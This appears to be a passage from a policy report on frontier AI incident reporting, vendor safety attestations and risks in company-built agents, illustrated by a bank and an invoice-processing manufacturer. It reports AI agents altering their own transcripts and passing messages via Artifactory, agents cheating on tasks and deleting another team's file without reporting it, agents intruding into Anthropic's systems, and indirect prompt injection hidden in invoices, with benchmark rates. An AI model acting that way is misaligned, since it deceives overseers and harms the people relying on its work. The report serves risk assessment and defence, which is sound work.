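
1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
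3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions;
5. specify which data frontier developers must preserve;
6. test safe harbours that give developers a reason to report early and candidly;
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

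Several of these recommendations respond to the Hugging Face breach. With better attribution, Hugging Face could have learned sooner whose agents were in its systems. It found out four days after disclosing the breach publicly. Rules on preserving data matter more when agents try to alter their own transcripts. SB 53 already partly implements the second recommendation, because it does not exempt models that a developer uses only internally. The main obstacle to coverage in July was how much harm the law requires.

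A near-miss rule would have mattered before the breach, because the activity in late May and the alert of 27 June were both warnings. A duty to report them might have helped OpenAI before it helped any regulator, since someone would have had to collect such observations in one place. But a reporting rule works only if the people who see the evidence recognise its importance. The staff who handled the June alert saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and still judged that the run could continue.

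METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This would address the main weakness of the July review. The law would also have to specify who sets the scope, because if the developer did, a legally required investigation could leave out the same questions as the July review.

### The case against wider duties

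Investigations take a lot of work. METR's six days on site covered little more than one week of activity, and OpenAI's response drew in teams from across the company. Putting that much work into every near miss would make no sense. Arnold and Llerena accept this and, like Wei and Heim, favour phased reports. They also suggest periodic reports for less urgent events. A notice of a few sentences takes little effort, so the concern about workload applies mainly to investigations, which GovAI would reserve for sufficiently serious cases.

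The volume of reports is harder to deal with. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million contained an attempt to get around a restriction, each billion runs would produce a thousand reports, and a state office with a few staff could easily miss the important one. So California's emergency office has some reason to resist requiring a report for every incident.

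Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that change what the government or public understands about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or cyber, and failures of safety or security. The aim is sensible, but the test is vague, and they want an agency to have the power to refine it by regulation. Minor attempts could be reported as periodic totals, while anything that reached another organisation's systems could require its own report.

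Wider reporting duties could also discourage companies from looking for problems. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because it chose to review old runs, and a company that expected a penalty for each discovery might not review its logs. Arnold and Llerena similarly write that when duties apply only if a developer carries out a risk assessment, the developer has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly unless the law sets a minimum standard for it.

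Safe harbours are the usual way to encourage candid reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal, would shield companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme, and suggests legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Preventing a regulator from using a report as evidence is a fairly small concession, but immunity for the incident itself would leave a company like Hugging Face to bear the cost of someone else's experiment. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot seems right, since nobody has yet shown how much protection AI developers need before they will report candidly.

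The last objection is that wider duties would put more confidential information, such as unfixed flaws and trade secrets, into reports. OpenAI considered even its agents' written reasoning so sensitive that it limited METR to thirty direct excerpts.

Arnold and Llerena agree that companies need clear assurances, but they criticise state laws that tightly restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments. Under these laws, a warning could stay with an agency that is unable to act on it. They would let the information reach federal officials and, where appropriate, vulnerable companies. Security researchers already have a workable way to share such information, which OpenAI followed with JFrog. They first tell the company that can fix the flaw, then publish the details later.

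## What does a vendor's safety attestation promise, and how can it be checked?

Developers send incident reports to regulators in confidence, so a bank choosing an AI vendor cannot read them. The bank has to rely largely on what the vendor tells it in sales questionnaires, contracts, auditors' reports and certificates. Buyers tend to treat all these documents alike, as proof of safety, but they differ in who makes the statement, what anyone checked, and what happens if the statement is false.

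| Form | Who makes the statement | What supports it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own statement, such as a questionnaire answer | The vendor | Whatever the vendor did internally | The buyer may sue for misrepresentation, if it relied on the statement and the contract does not rule this out |
| Contractual warranty | The vendor | A promise to pay if the statement is untrue | The buyer can claim damages, usually up to a cap |
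| Assessor's report | An independent firm, usually alongside a statement by the vendor's management | Tests of named controls | The buyer may have a claim against the vendor, but the assessor normally limits who can rely on the report |
| Accredited certificate | A certification body whose competence another body has checked | An audit against a published standard | The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, but does not compensate the buyer |

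The strength of the evidence for a safety claim does not always match the buyer's remedy if the claim is false. A buyer can claim damages if a vendor's warranty proves untrue, even if nobody tested what the vendor warranted, but may have no claim against anyone over a certificate issued after weeks of careful auditing.

### What the frontier laws require instead

The California, New York and Illinois laws do not require a developer to certify to its customers that a model is safe, and neither do the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The state laws ban certain false statements, New York's also requires registration, and the AI Act entitles some business customers to technical documentation.

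#### False statements

California's SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it has implemented and complied with its frontier AI framework. The ban is not limited to published documents, so it should cover an answer in a bank's questionnaire or a remark in a sales meeting.

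A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a sales manager tells the bank that the company's model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. She believes this because it was true of last year's model, but the company's testers have since found that the current model can. She spoke in good faith, but repeating an old result without checking was probably not reasonable. The statute does not settle whether a court should consider what she knew or what the company knew.

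Much of what the bank wants to know is outside the ban. The ban does not cover a false claim that a payments agent never leaks account numbers, because that is not a claim about catastrophic risk. Nor does it cover any statement by a software firm that builds its product on another company's model, because such a firm is not a frontier developer. Vague reassurance, such as "safety is central to our work", is hard to prove false.

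California's civil penalty for a false statement does not compensate a customer. The New York Legislature adopted the same ban and exception, and customers cannot sue under its act. Both laws leave other legal remedies intact, so a misled customer can still sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation. New York also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. A developer could use this argument against a customer that gave an agent too many permissions.

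#### Registration in New York

When New York registers a developer, it only collects details of the company's identity, contacts and owners. It does not assess safety, so registration is not a mark of official approval, although a vendor might present it as one.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current registration. It must renew the registration every two years, or earlier if the model changes owners or the registered information changes materially.

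#### Documentation under the AI Act

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act is closer to what a business customer needs. It requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. At a minimum, it covers:

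- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system that can use it;
- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- the release date and how the provider distributes the model;
- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed to integrate the model, such as instructions and tools;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it.

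The transparency chapter of the EU Code of Practice turns these requirements into a Model Documentation Form. The form marks which entries are for the AI Office, for national authorities and for companies building on the model. A signatory must keep the form up to date and retain old versions for ten years. If a company needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the signatory should normally supply it within 14 days of the request.

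The minimum list does not include safety test results, so a provider could complete every entry without telling customers how often the model follows malicious instructions. A customer could argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without that figure. The provider might reply that the figure is confidential, since Article 53 also protects trade secrets.

A customer's right to the model's documentation depends on what the customer does. A bank that builds its own payments agent on a model can ask for the documentation. If the bank buys a finished agent, the software firm that built it has that right, and the bank must ask the firm. Providers of open-source models don't have to supply the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

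Article 47 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that scores loan applicants, to sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. The declaration covers the system rather than the frontier model inside it. Providers assess most stand-alone systems themselves, so they can sign the declaration without an outside review. These duties start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

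### Certificates and assessors' reports

The law requires little attestation, so vendors have turned to private standards. Three of these standards, which AI buyers are likely to encounter, work quite differently from one another.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to identify AI risks, deal with them and review the results. Certificates are issued by certification bodies, not by ISO. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out the competence and procedures those bodies need.

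SOC 2 is a type of report designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The result is an auditor's opinion rather than a certification, although people speak of "SOC 2 certification". The report also describes the system and the tests, and lists any exceptions the auditor found, which are often the most useful part.

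AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 Type 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The management of AI within a scope the organisation defines | Controls over a described service | An AI agent and the controls around it |
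| Who assesses it | A certification body, preferably accredited | An independent accounting firm | An auditor approved under the scheme |
| Does the assessor test how the AI behaves? | Not as a condition of the certificate | Not normally | Yes, including with simulated attacks |
| Renewal | Every three years, with yearly surveillance audits | A new report, usually every year | Every year, with technical tests at least quarterly |

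#### Why a management certificate says little about a model

Suppose two companies sell payments agents. One decides to tolerate one unauthorised payment in every 100 transactions, and the other tolerates one in every 100,000. Each documents its decision, assigns someone to monitor the rate, and reviews the figures every quarter. Both could obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the standard does not set a maximum error rate for payments agents. The auditor checks whether each company has a sound process and follows it. A buyer could not learn from the certificates that one company tolerates a rate of unauthorised payments a thousand times higher than the other's.

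A certificate lasts three years, and a vendor may replace the underlying model several times in that period. The yearly surveillance audits check that the management system still works, which is not the same as testing each new model.

The certificate still has some value, although it does not measure the product. A company with a named person responsible for AI incidents is more likely to notice one, and buyers benefit from knowing before an emergency that someone has that job. Certification also saves a vendor from answering the same governance questions for hundreds of customers.

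AIUC-1 comes closer to such a measurement because assessors try to make the agent fail, but its results still depend on the configuration they test. If they test an agent that can read invoices, and the vendor later lets it make payments, the earlier results provide little evidence about the new risk. Insurers lose money on dangerous products, so the scheme's link with insurance gives it a reason to find them. But the scheme also earns more when more vendors obtain certificates, and it does not yet have a long enough record of insurance claims to show which incentive is stronger.

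Buyers should read the scope of each of these documents first. In a SOC 2 report, the scope includes how suppliers are treated. The vendor can use the "carve-out method" to exclude a supplier's controls from the examination, but the report must still describe what the supplier does. The vendor may also assume that its customers have certain controls of their own, in which case the auditor's conclusion holds only if they do.

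### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT, as Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. They were working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for security flaws. By Cathedral's account, they reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

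The 12-hour figure leaves out several days in which Cathedral tried and failed to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside tools, according to Anthropic's account in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited part of its sales, HR and IT systems, including some business contact details for customers and partners, and basic user account records. It said they had not reached customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, source code or weights.

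Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

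Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Washington Post's request. He considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, but he also called the risk from connected third-party applications a huge problem for everyone. His assessment seems fair, since no one has shown that Anthropic's most sensitive systems were breached, and many companies leave open the route that worked.

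For a buyer, the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Cathedral got into internal systems but, according to Anthropic, not into the part that handles customers' conversations. A vendor's security report might or might not have covered the weak point, depending on its scope. If it covered only the systems that run a model for customers, it could be completely accurate even while an intruder read those customers' details in the sales software.

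Contracts raise a similar problem. If a contract requires notice only when someone gains access to "customer content", defined as what the customer sends to the model and receives back, the vendor might have no duty to tell the bank that an intruder had seen the bank's contact and account records. Those records would help a criminal write a convincing forged invoice. A bank could ask for a wider definition that includes any information about its staff and accounts, wherever the vendor keeps it.

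The buyer should also ask which outside applications can reach those records and when someone last tested the connections. Chowdhary notes that neither side has named the software suppliers or the flaws, so a buyer cannot tell from the public accounts whether it uses the same products. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it. This is reassuring about this episode but does not show how Anthropic supervises its other suppliers.

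### What the US government asks of contractors

Governments can write stronger contract terms than most private buyers can. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies what to put in their AI contracts, and the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates many of the contracts they buy through.

OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor and to bar vendors from training public models on non-public government data without explicit consent. A December 2025 memorandum on large language models, M-26-04, tells agencies to obtain at least an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad outputs. It also requires contract terms on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", following a July 2025 executive order against what the administration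 calls "woke AI". These terms concern political bias in a model's answers more than its potential to cause a catastrophe.

GSA has gone through several versions of its own clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the draft from early in the year, would have applied to contracts for AI capabilities in general. By June, the proposed clause was about safeguarding data in large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that this draft dropped a licence to use the contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also:

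- excluded trade secrets from the documentation a contractor must hand over;
- capped what a contractor would owe for decommissioning a system;
- gave the contractor written notice and a chance to fix a breach before the government could terminate the contract for cause;
- protected data the contractor already had.

GSA issued the clause's final wording in the autumn as a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from the standing acquisition rules before it completes formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October and included some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA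 AI acquisitions clause*).

The drafts placed these duties on the prime contractor, the company with the direct contract. That company may be a reseller that did not help train the model. To make a truthful statement about the model, the reseller needs matching promises from the developer. Otherwise it accepts liability for facts it cannot check.

Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe the federal government three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Private individuals, including the contractor's own staff, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. The false statement must be material to the government's decision to pay. If officials knew that a model had failed a promised test and kept paying, the contractor would have a good argument that the test did not matter to them.

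Federal contracts may also limit what other customers learn. California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If such a contract prohibited a developer from publishing certain risk assessments, it could override the state duty to summarise them. Private buyers, who would not have seen the contract, would then receive a less detailed transparency report.

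### What vendors' own contracts promise

Companies without the government's bargaining power often buy on the vendor's standard terms. The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 contained narrow safety promises. OpenAI warranted that its services would conform in all material respects to their documentation, while Anthropic provided its services largely "as is". Both capped most liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. If a bank paid $240,000 a year and lost $3 million to forged invoices, it could recover at most 8% of its loss, and only after proving a breach.

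Under the same terms, ordinary customers could ask for security reports such as SOC 2 but had no general right to inspect safety tests. The promises to notify customers of incidents mainly concerned personal data, so a vendor that found its model deceiving users might not have had to tell the customers running it. Large customers can negotiate better terms, and a bank usually has to, because its regulators expect it to supervise important suppliers.

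Vendors have reasonable grounds for being careful about what they promise. A language model's output varies with the input, the vendor does not control what the customer connects it to, and a customer paying a few thousand dollars a month could lose millions. No company could offer unlimited cover for every use at that price. Vendors therefore can't reasonably promise that the model will never make a mistake, but buyers can ask for more limited promises. For example, a vendor could warrant that it ran a named test on a named version and reported the result accurately, since it controls both the testing and the reporting.

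Model changes need separate treatment because a warranty about one version can lose its value as soon as the vendor changes the model. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, argues that such notice is not enough. The GSA clause combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and testing by the buyer, and Zava recommends that private companies copy this structure when they renew contracts.

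Suppose a vendor announces on 1 March that it will replace a model on 30 April, but opens access to the new one only on 25 April. The bank gets 60 days' notice but only five days to test. If the contract gave the bank access from the day of the announcement, it could spend all 60 days running old invoices through both models and comparing the results. It would also need the right to stay on the old model, or leave without a penalty, if the new one did worse, because testing is of little use to a buyer that must accept the replacement anyway.

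### A certificate, a system card and a questionnaire

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a bank is about to buy a payments agent from a software firm. The agent runs on a frontier model from a large developer. The firm sends its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the developer's system card and a completed security questionnaire. The bank's risk team lists the claims that matter most.

| Claim | Evidence | Date | Version covered | Remedy if false |
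|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm manages AI risk to an international standard (certificate) | A certification body's audit | May 2025, valid for three years | The firm's document-search product | The certifier can withdraw the certificate |
| The model took an unauthorised action in 2% of simulated office tasks (system card) | The developer's own test | September 2026 | Model 3.0, but the agent now runs 3.2 | Uncertain; the bank has no contract with the developer |
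| The model cannot give expert-level help with a biological weapon (system card) | Tests by the developer and an outside evaluator | September 2026 | Model 3.0 | A state penalty, unless the good-faith exception applies |
| An outside firm tested the agent against malicious instructions hidden in invoices (questionnaire) | A two-page summary | March 2026 | The agent before it could make payments | Damages up to the cap, if the contract includes the answer |
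| A person approves every payment to a new supplier (questionnaire) | None attached | January 2027 | The current agent | Damages up to the cap, if the contract includes the answer |

Even if every statement in the table is true, the bank knows very little about the agent it is buying. The certificate covers a different product. The card's 2% figure comes from a different version of the model and from tasks that may not involve payments. The outside test is relevant, but it was done before the firm gave the agent its most dangerous ability. The only claim about the current agent comes with no evidence.

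That claim is also the easiest to check. The bank can ask for a test copy of the agent and send it 300 invoices from invented suppliers. If the agent tries to pay even one without approval, the answer in the questionnaire is false. If it tries to pay none, the bank can be about 95% confident that the agent would do so less than 1% of the time, using the rule of thumb of three divided by the number of trials. This holds only if the invoices resemble those the agent will receive. A fraudster will choose the kind most likely to work, so the bank should also have someone attack the agent.

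The bank should then ask for the outside test to be redone with payments switched on, and for the developer's results on model 3.2. The firm may not be able to get those results if the developer treats 3.2 as a minor update. In that case, the bank can run its own comparison or ask to stay on 3.0, if the developer still offers it as a fixed version. Many developers provide both a fixed version of a model and a general name that always points to the latest one. If a questionnaire gives only the general name, the buyer can't tell which version the answers describe.

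The bank needs to consider its remedy before it signs. Commercial contracts often include an "entire agreement" clause, under which the written contract replaces anything the parties said earlier, so the firm's questionnaire answers may have no contractual force. The bank can attach the important answers to the contract as warranties, require the firm to correct them when something changes, and ask for a higher liability cap for unauthorised payments. The firm might reasonably refuse to warrant the model's error rate, since another company trains and updates the model, but it has much less reason to refuse a warranty on the approval step, which is part of its own product.

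## What do reports about a model leave out about the system a company builds with it?

The bank in the last example bought a finished agent. Many companies build their own on a vendor's model, and the vendor and its testers haven't examined most of what these companies add. Suppose a manufacturer receives about 4,000 supplier invoices a month by email, and its IT staff have built an accounts-payable agent on a frontier model. The agent reads each invoice, searches the supplier records, compares the invoice with the purchase order and schedules a payment.

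The model only produces text. When an invoice arrives by email, the manufacturer's software sends the model standing instructions and the contents of the email. The model returns a request, for example to search the records for a particular supplier. The software runs the search through a company account and sends back the result, and the model returns its next request. If that request is for a payment, the software schedules it, but passes amounts above $10,000 to a clerk first.

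The vendor has published a system card for the model, and an outside evaluator tested it before release. That work covers the agent's parts unevenly:

| Part | In this agent | Covered by the vendor's reports or outside tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A frontier model that the software reaches over the internet | Yes, for the version tested |
| Instructions | Two pages on matching invoices and when to ask for help | No; the testers wrote their own |
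| Retrieved data | Emails, supplier records, purchase orders | No; at best, similar documents in a simulation |
| Tools | Searching records, editing records, scheduling payments | Partly; some tests used simulated office software |
| Permissions | One company account that can do all of the above | No |
| Human approval | A clerk checks payments above $10,000 | No |

### What the provider has to foresee

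The Code of Practice covers these parts to some extent. The European Commission's chapter on safety and security applies to models, not AI systems, but one of its recitals has signatories consider the software that others may build around a model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. This software can make safeguards more or less effective. The Model Report must also explain the provider's assumptions about how customers will integrate the model, and how uncertain those assumptions are.

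A provider could reasonably assume that some customers will build invoice agents that schedule payments, with a person approving the large ones, but it could not know that the clerk at this manufacturer spends about 20 seconds on each approval.

A provider may have to update its report if customers start using the model in a materially different way, but the time limit starts only when the provider becomes aware of the change. The European Commission expects signatories to monitor a model inside their own products. For other companies' products, its examples of monitoring include user feedback, reporting forms and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. These might show the provider that the manufacturer is using the model to process invoices, but not what the company account can do or how carefully the clerk reads.

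Better information would not necessarily lead to an update, because the duty to update concerns systemic risk. If the manufacturer raised its approval limit from $10,000 to $250,000, one bad payment could cost it 25 times as much, but the Model Report would still be accurate. Any update would go to the AI Office, and the Code does not require the office to share it with the manufacturer.

### Losses too small for the frontier laws

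If an agent processed 4,000 invoices a month and paid one in 200 twice, it would make 20 duplicate payments a month. At an average of $5,000 each, the company would overpay by $100,000, though suppliers would return some of it. The system card could still be accurate in describing the model's catastrophic risk as low, because the assessment behind that description did not cover duplicate payments.

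Developers do publish some results on ordinary mistakes, such as the rate of unintended actions in the card for GPT-6 Astra. Evidence from outside the laboratories is plentiful but rough. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports by users whose agents misbehaved. An automated classifier sorted the reports. It labelled 1,566 as overeagerness, 622 as destructive actions and 237 as unauthorised access, though one report can have several labels. About 79% described no real damage or a loss the user could recover, 17.1% described a loss with a real cost to recover, and 3.4% described irreversible or critical harm.

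Nobody has verified these reports, and the project found them on programmers' sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. People also rarely post about an agent that did its job. The manufacturer therefore can't estimate a failure rate from the collection, but it is a good source of things to test for.

The manufacturer can set its own threshold for a serious event. It might count any payment to a wrong account, any duplicate above $1,000 and any change to a supplier record that nobody requested, including those a clerk caught in time. It also needs a way to decide which of its AI systems to review this closely. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that autonomy, deployment context and tool use indicate risk better than training compute does. They wrote for regulators in New York, but the criteria also work well inside a company. An agent that schedules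 payments needs a fuller review than one that summarises invoices, even if both use the same model.

### Instructions hidden in an invoice

A fraudster can hide a sentence in an invoice, in white text on a white background, telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks and that it should update the record. The clerk doesn't see the sentence, but the software extracts it with the rest of the page. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works because the model receives the company's instructions and the fraudster's as text in the same input, and only its training determines which it follows.

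In March and April 2025, Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI systems for safety, ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute in which people attacked agents built on 22 models. About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The Decoder reported that the successful attacks included unauthorised access to data and illegal financial transactions, and that no developer's system resisted every attack.

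Newer models do better, though results vary widely. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* adds attacks to realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and measures how often the attacker achieves a result such as data theft or ransomware. Across 22 models, the attack success rate ranged from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. It was 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2.

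PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and designed the benchmark to defeat leading models, so its rates are probably higher than the manufacturer would see from ordinary spam. But a determined fraudster can keep trying. If each invoice had an independent 2.4% chance of success, 100 invoices would give him about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. Choosing the best model on the list helps, but it isn't enough to protect an inbox that anyone can write to.

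It is more dependable to separate reading the invoice from acting on it. The manufacturer can give the model no tools and have it extract only a few fields, such as the supplier number, purchase order and amount. Ordinary code then checks those fields against the purchase order and takes the bank details from the supplier file, never from the invoice. A sentence hidden in the invoice can still corrupt a field, but it can't redirect the payment. When a supplier changes banks, an employee confirms the new details by calling a number already on file.

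### Permissions the agent doesn't need

The IT staff built the first version of the agent in a hurry and gave it an account much like a senior accountant's. Granting too much access is easy because a missing permission causes an error on the first day, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

| Access | First version | What the task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Read and send from the whole finance mailbox | Read one folder of invoices |
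| Supplier records | Read and edit | Read |
| Payments | Any number, to any account, up to $10,000 each without approval | Accounts on file only, with a daily total of $100,000 |

Without a daily total, a fault that repeated 200 times overnight could send out $2 million, and every payment would be within the limit.

Broad access seems to be common. Matias and Zhang report that half of the agents downloaded by early 2026 were built for unconstrained environments, and that most of these could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Many agent tools supported finance and business operations. These findings reflect how developers designed the agents, and a careful company could have restricted them after downloading.

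An instruction such as "never edit supplier records" may not stop an agent that still has permission to edit them. Kouremetis (2026) tested roughly this kind of safeguard in *Every Model Cheats*. The study gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, and all 1,518 records of the agents' work were audited for cheating. With no warning, models cheated in 33.0% of cases. The rate fell to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed prohibited behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under those instructions, and four cheated more with a warning than without one.

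The models in that study were solving hacking puzzles, which largely consist of finding ways around barriers, so an accounts-payable agent may well obey more often. The manufacturer still has no reason to rely on obedience, because the instruction is unnecessary if the account can't edit supplier records.

### How often do agents cheat?

"Reward hacking" is the usual term for when an agent meets its measure of success without doing the job properly. If the manufacturer tells its agent to clear the queue by five o'clock, the agent might mark invoices as matched without opening the purchase orders. The queue would be empty and the record would look normal.

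Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of safety tests launched on 1 December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, the tester asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

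A model's developer is a poor guide to its cheating rate. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%.

A gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8% should influence a purchase. Smaller gaps are less informative, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. There are also several reasons why a model's rate may not carry over to the manufacturer:

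- The score is an average. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, and the one bad scenario might be the one most like invoice matching.
- Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also means the manufacturer can't compare the tasks with its own in detail. Faisal notes that results for each of the 11 test environments are available, so it could at least look for the nearest one.
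- The manufacturer's instructions, tools and deadlines differ from Gray Swan's, and Kouremetis's results suggest that instructions alone can change the rate severalfold.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a milder version of paid evaluators' conflict of interest.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer to office work in one respect. It gave 13 models multi-step tasks with available shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, which the invoice agent might also do.

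These figures include only the cheating that a person or program noticed. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to read what its agents did and treats its rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case it reported, but warns that its tool may have missed others. The manufacturer has an advantage over both because it can check results against the purchase orders. If the agent claims to have opened an order, the manufacturer can check the database log to see whether it did.

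### Guessing when a field is missing

Some failures occur because a model answers when it doesn't know, rather than because it takes a shortcut. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics when introduced (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed at, out of those it could not answer correctly. A model can lower its rate by admitting when it doesn't know.

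In the autumn of 2026, the rates for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting.

The 59% is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers, so a model with a higher rate can still make fewer mistakes. Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions. One answers 900 correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 100, which makes 59 wrong answers. The second answers 500 correctly and guesses wrongly on only 15% of the rest, which makes 75. GPT-6.2 Astra is a knowledgeable model, second only to Claude Fable 5.2 on the test's measure of accuracy.

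The test also asks for facts from memory, whereas the invoice agent can look things up. The manufacturer needs to know what the agent does when a scan is too faint to read the order number. A model that tends to guess may supply a number that looks right, and one in a few hundred of these might match a real order. The IT staff can take 200 old invoices, delete one required field from each, and count how often the agent asks for help. They can also have the software reject any number that doesn't appear in the document.

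GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of all the models on Gray Swan's list but has the highest of these guessing rates. The Gemini 4 models guess far less, but the ones Gray Swan tested cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. A buyer would choose a different model depending on which table it read, so it needs to know which failure would harm it more and whether its own software can catch that failure.

### After fine-tuning

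The manufacturer might fine-tune the model on five years of its clerks' decisions so that it learns the company's habits. A vendor's tests normally cover the model as it was before a customer's fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, including those that make it refuse or hesitate, so it can weaken safeguards even if nobody intends it to. Under the Code, a provider's safeguards should withstand fine-tuning attacks, but only to the degree appropriate to how the provider distributes the model.

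Past decisions can teach bad habits too. If some clerks split large invoices into parts to stay below the approval limit, the model will learn to do the same, and it may also learn to cheat more generally. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested this using a dataset of 8,993 varied tasks. It found that fine-tuning on examples of minor cheating led to cheating on other kinds of task. Faisal mentions related research by Anthropic from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

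The training in both experiments rewarded or demonstrated cheating. A few split invoices among 200,000 honest decisions might not have the same effect, but the manufacturer can't know without testing. It should remove known workarounds from the training data, then run the same tests for hidden instructions, missing fields and refusals on the model before and after training. Often it could avoid the problem by putting the company's rules in the model's instructions instead of changing the weights.

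### When the vendor changes the model

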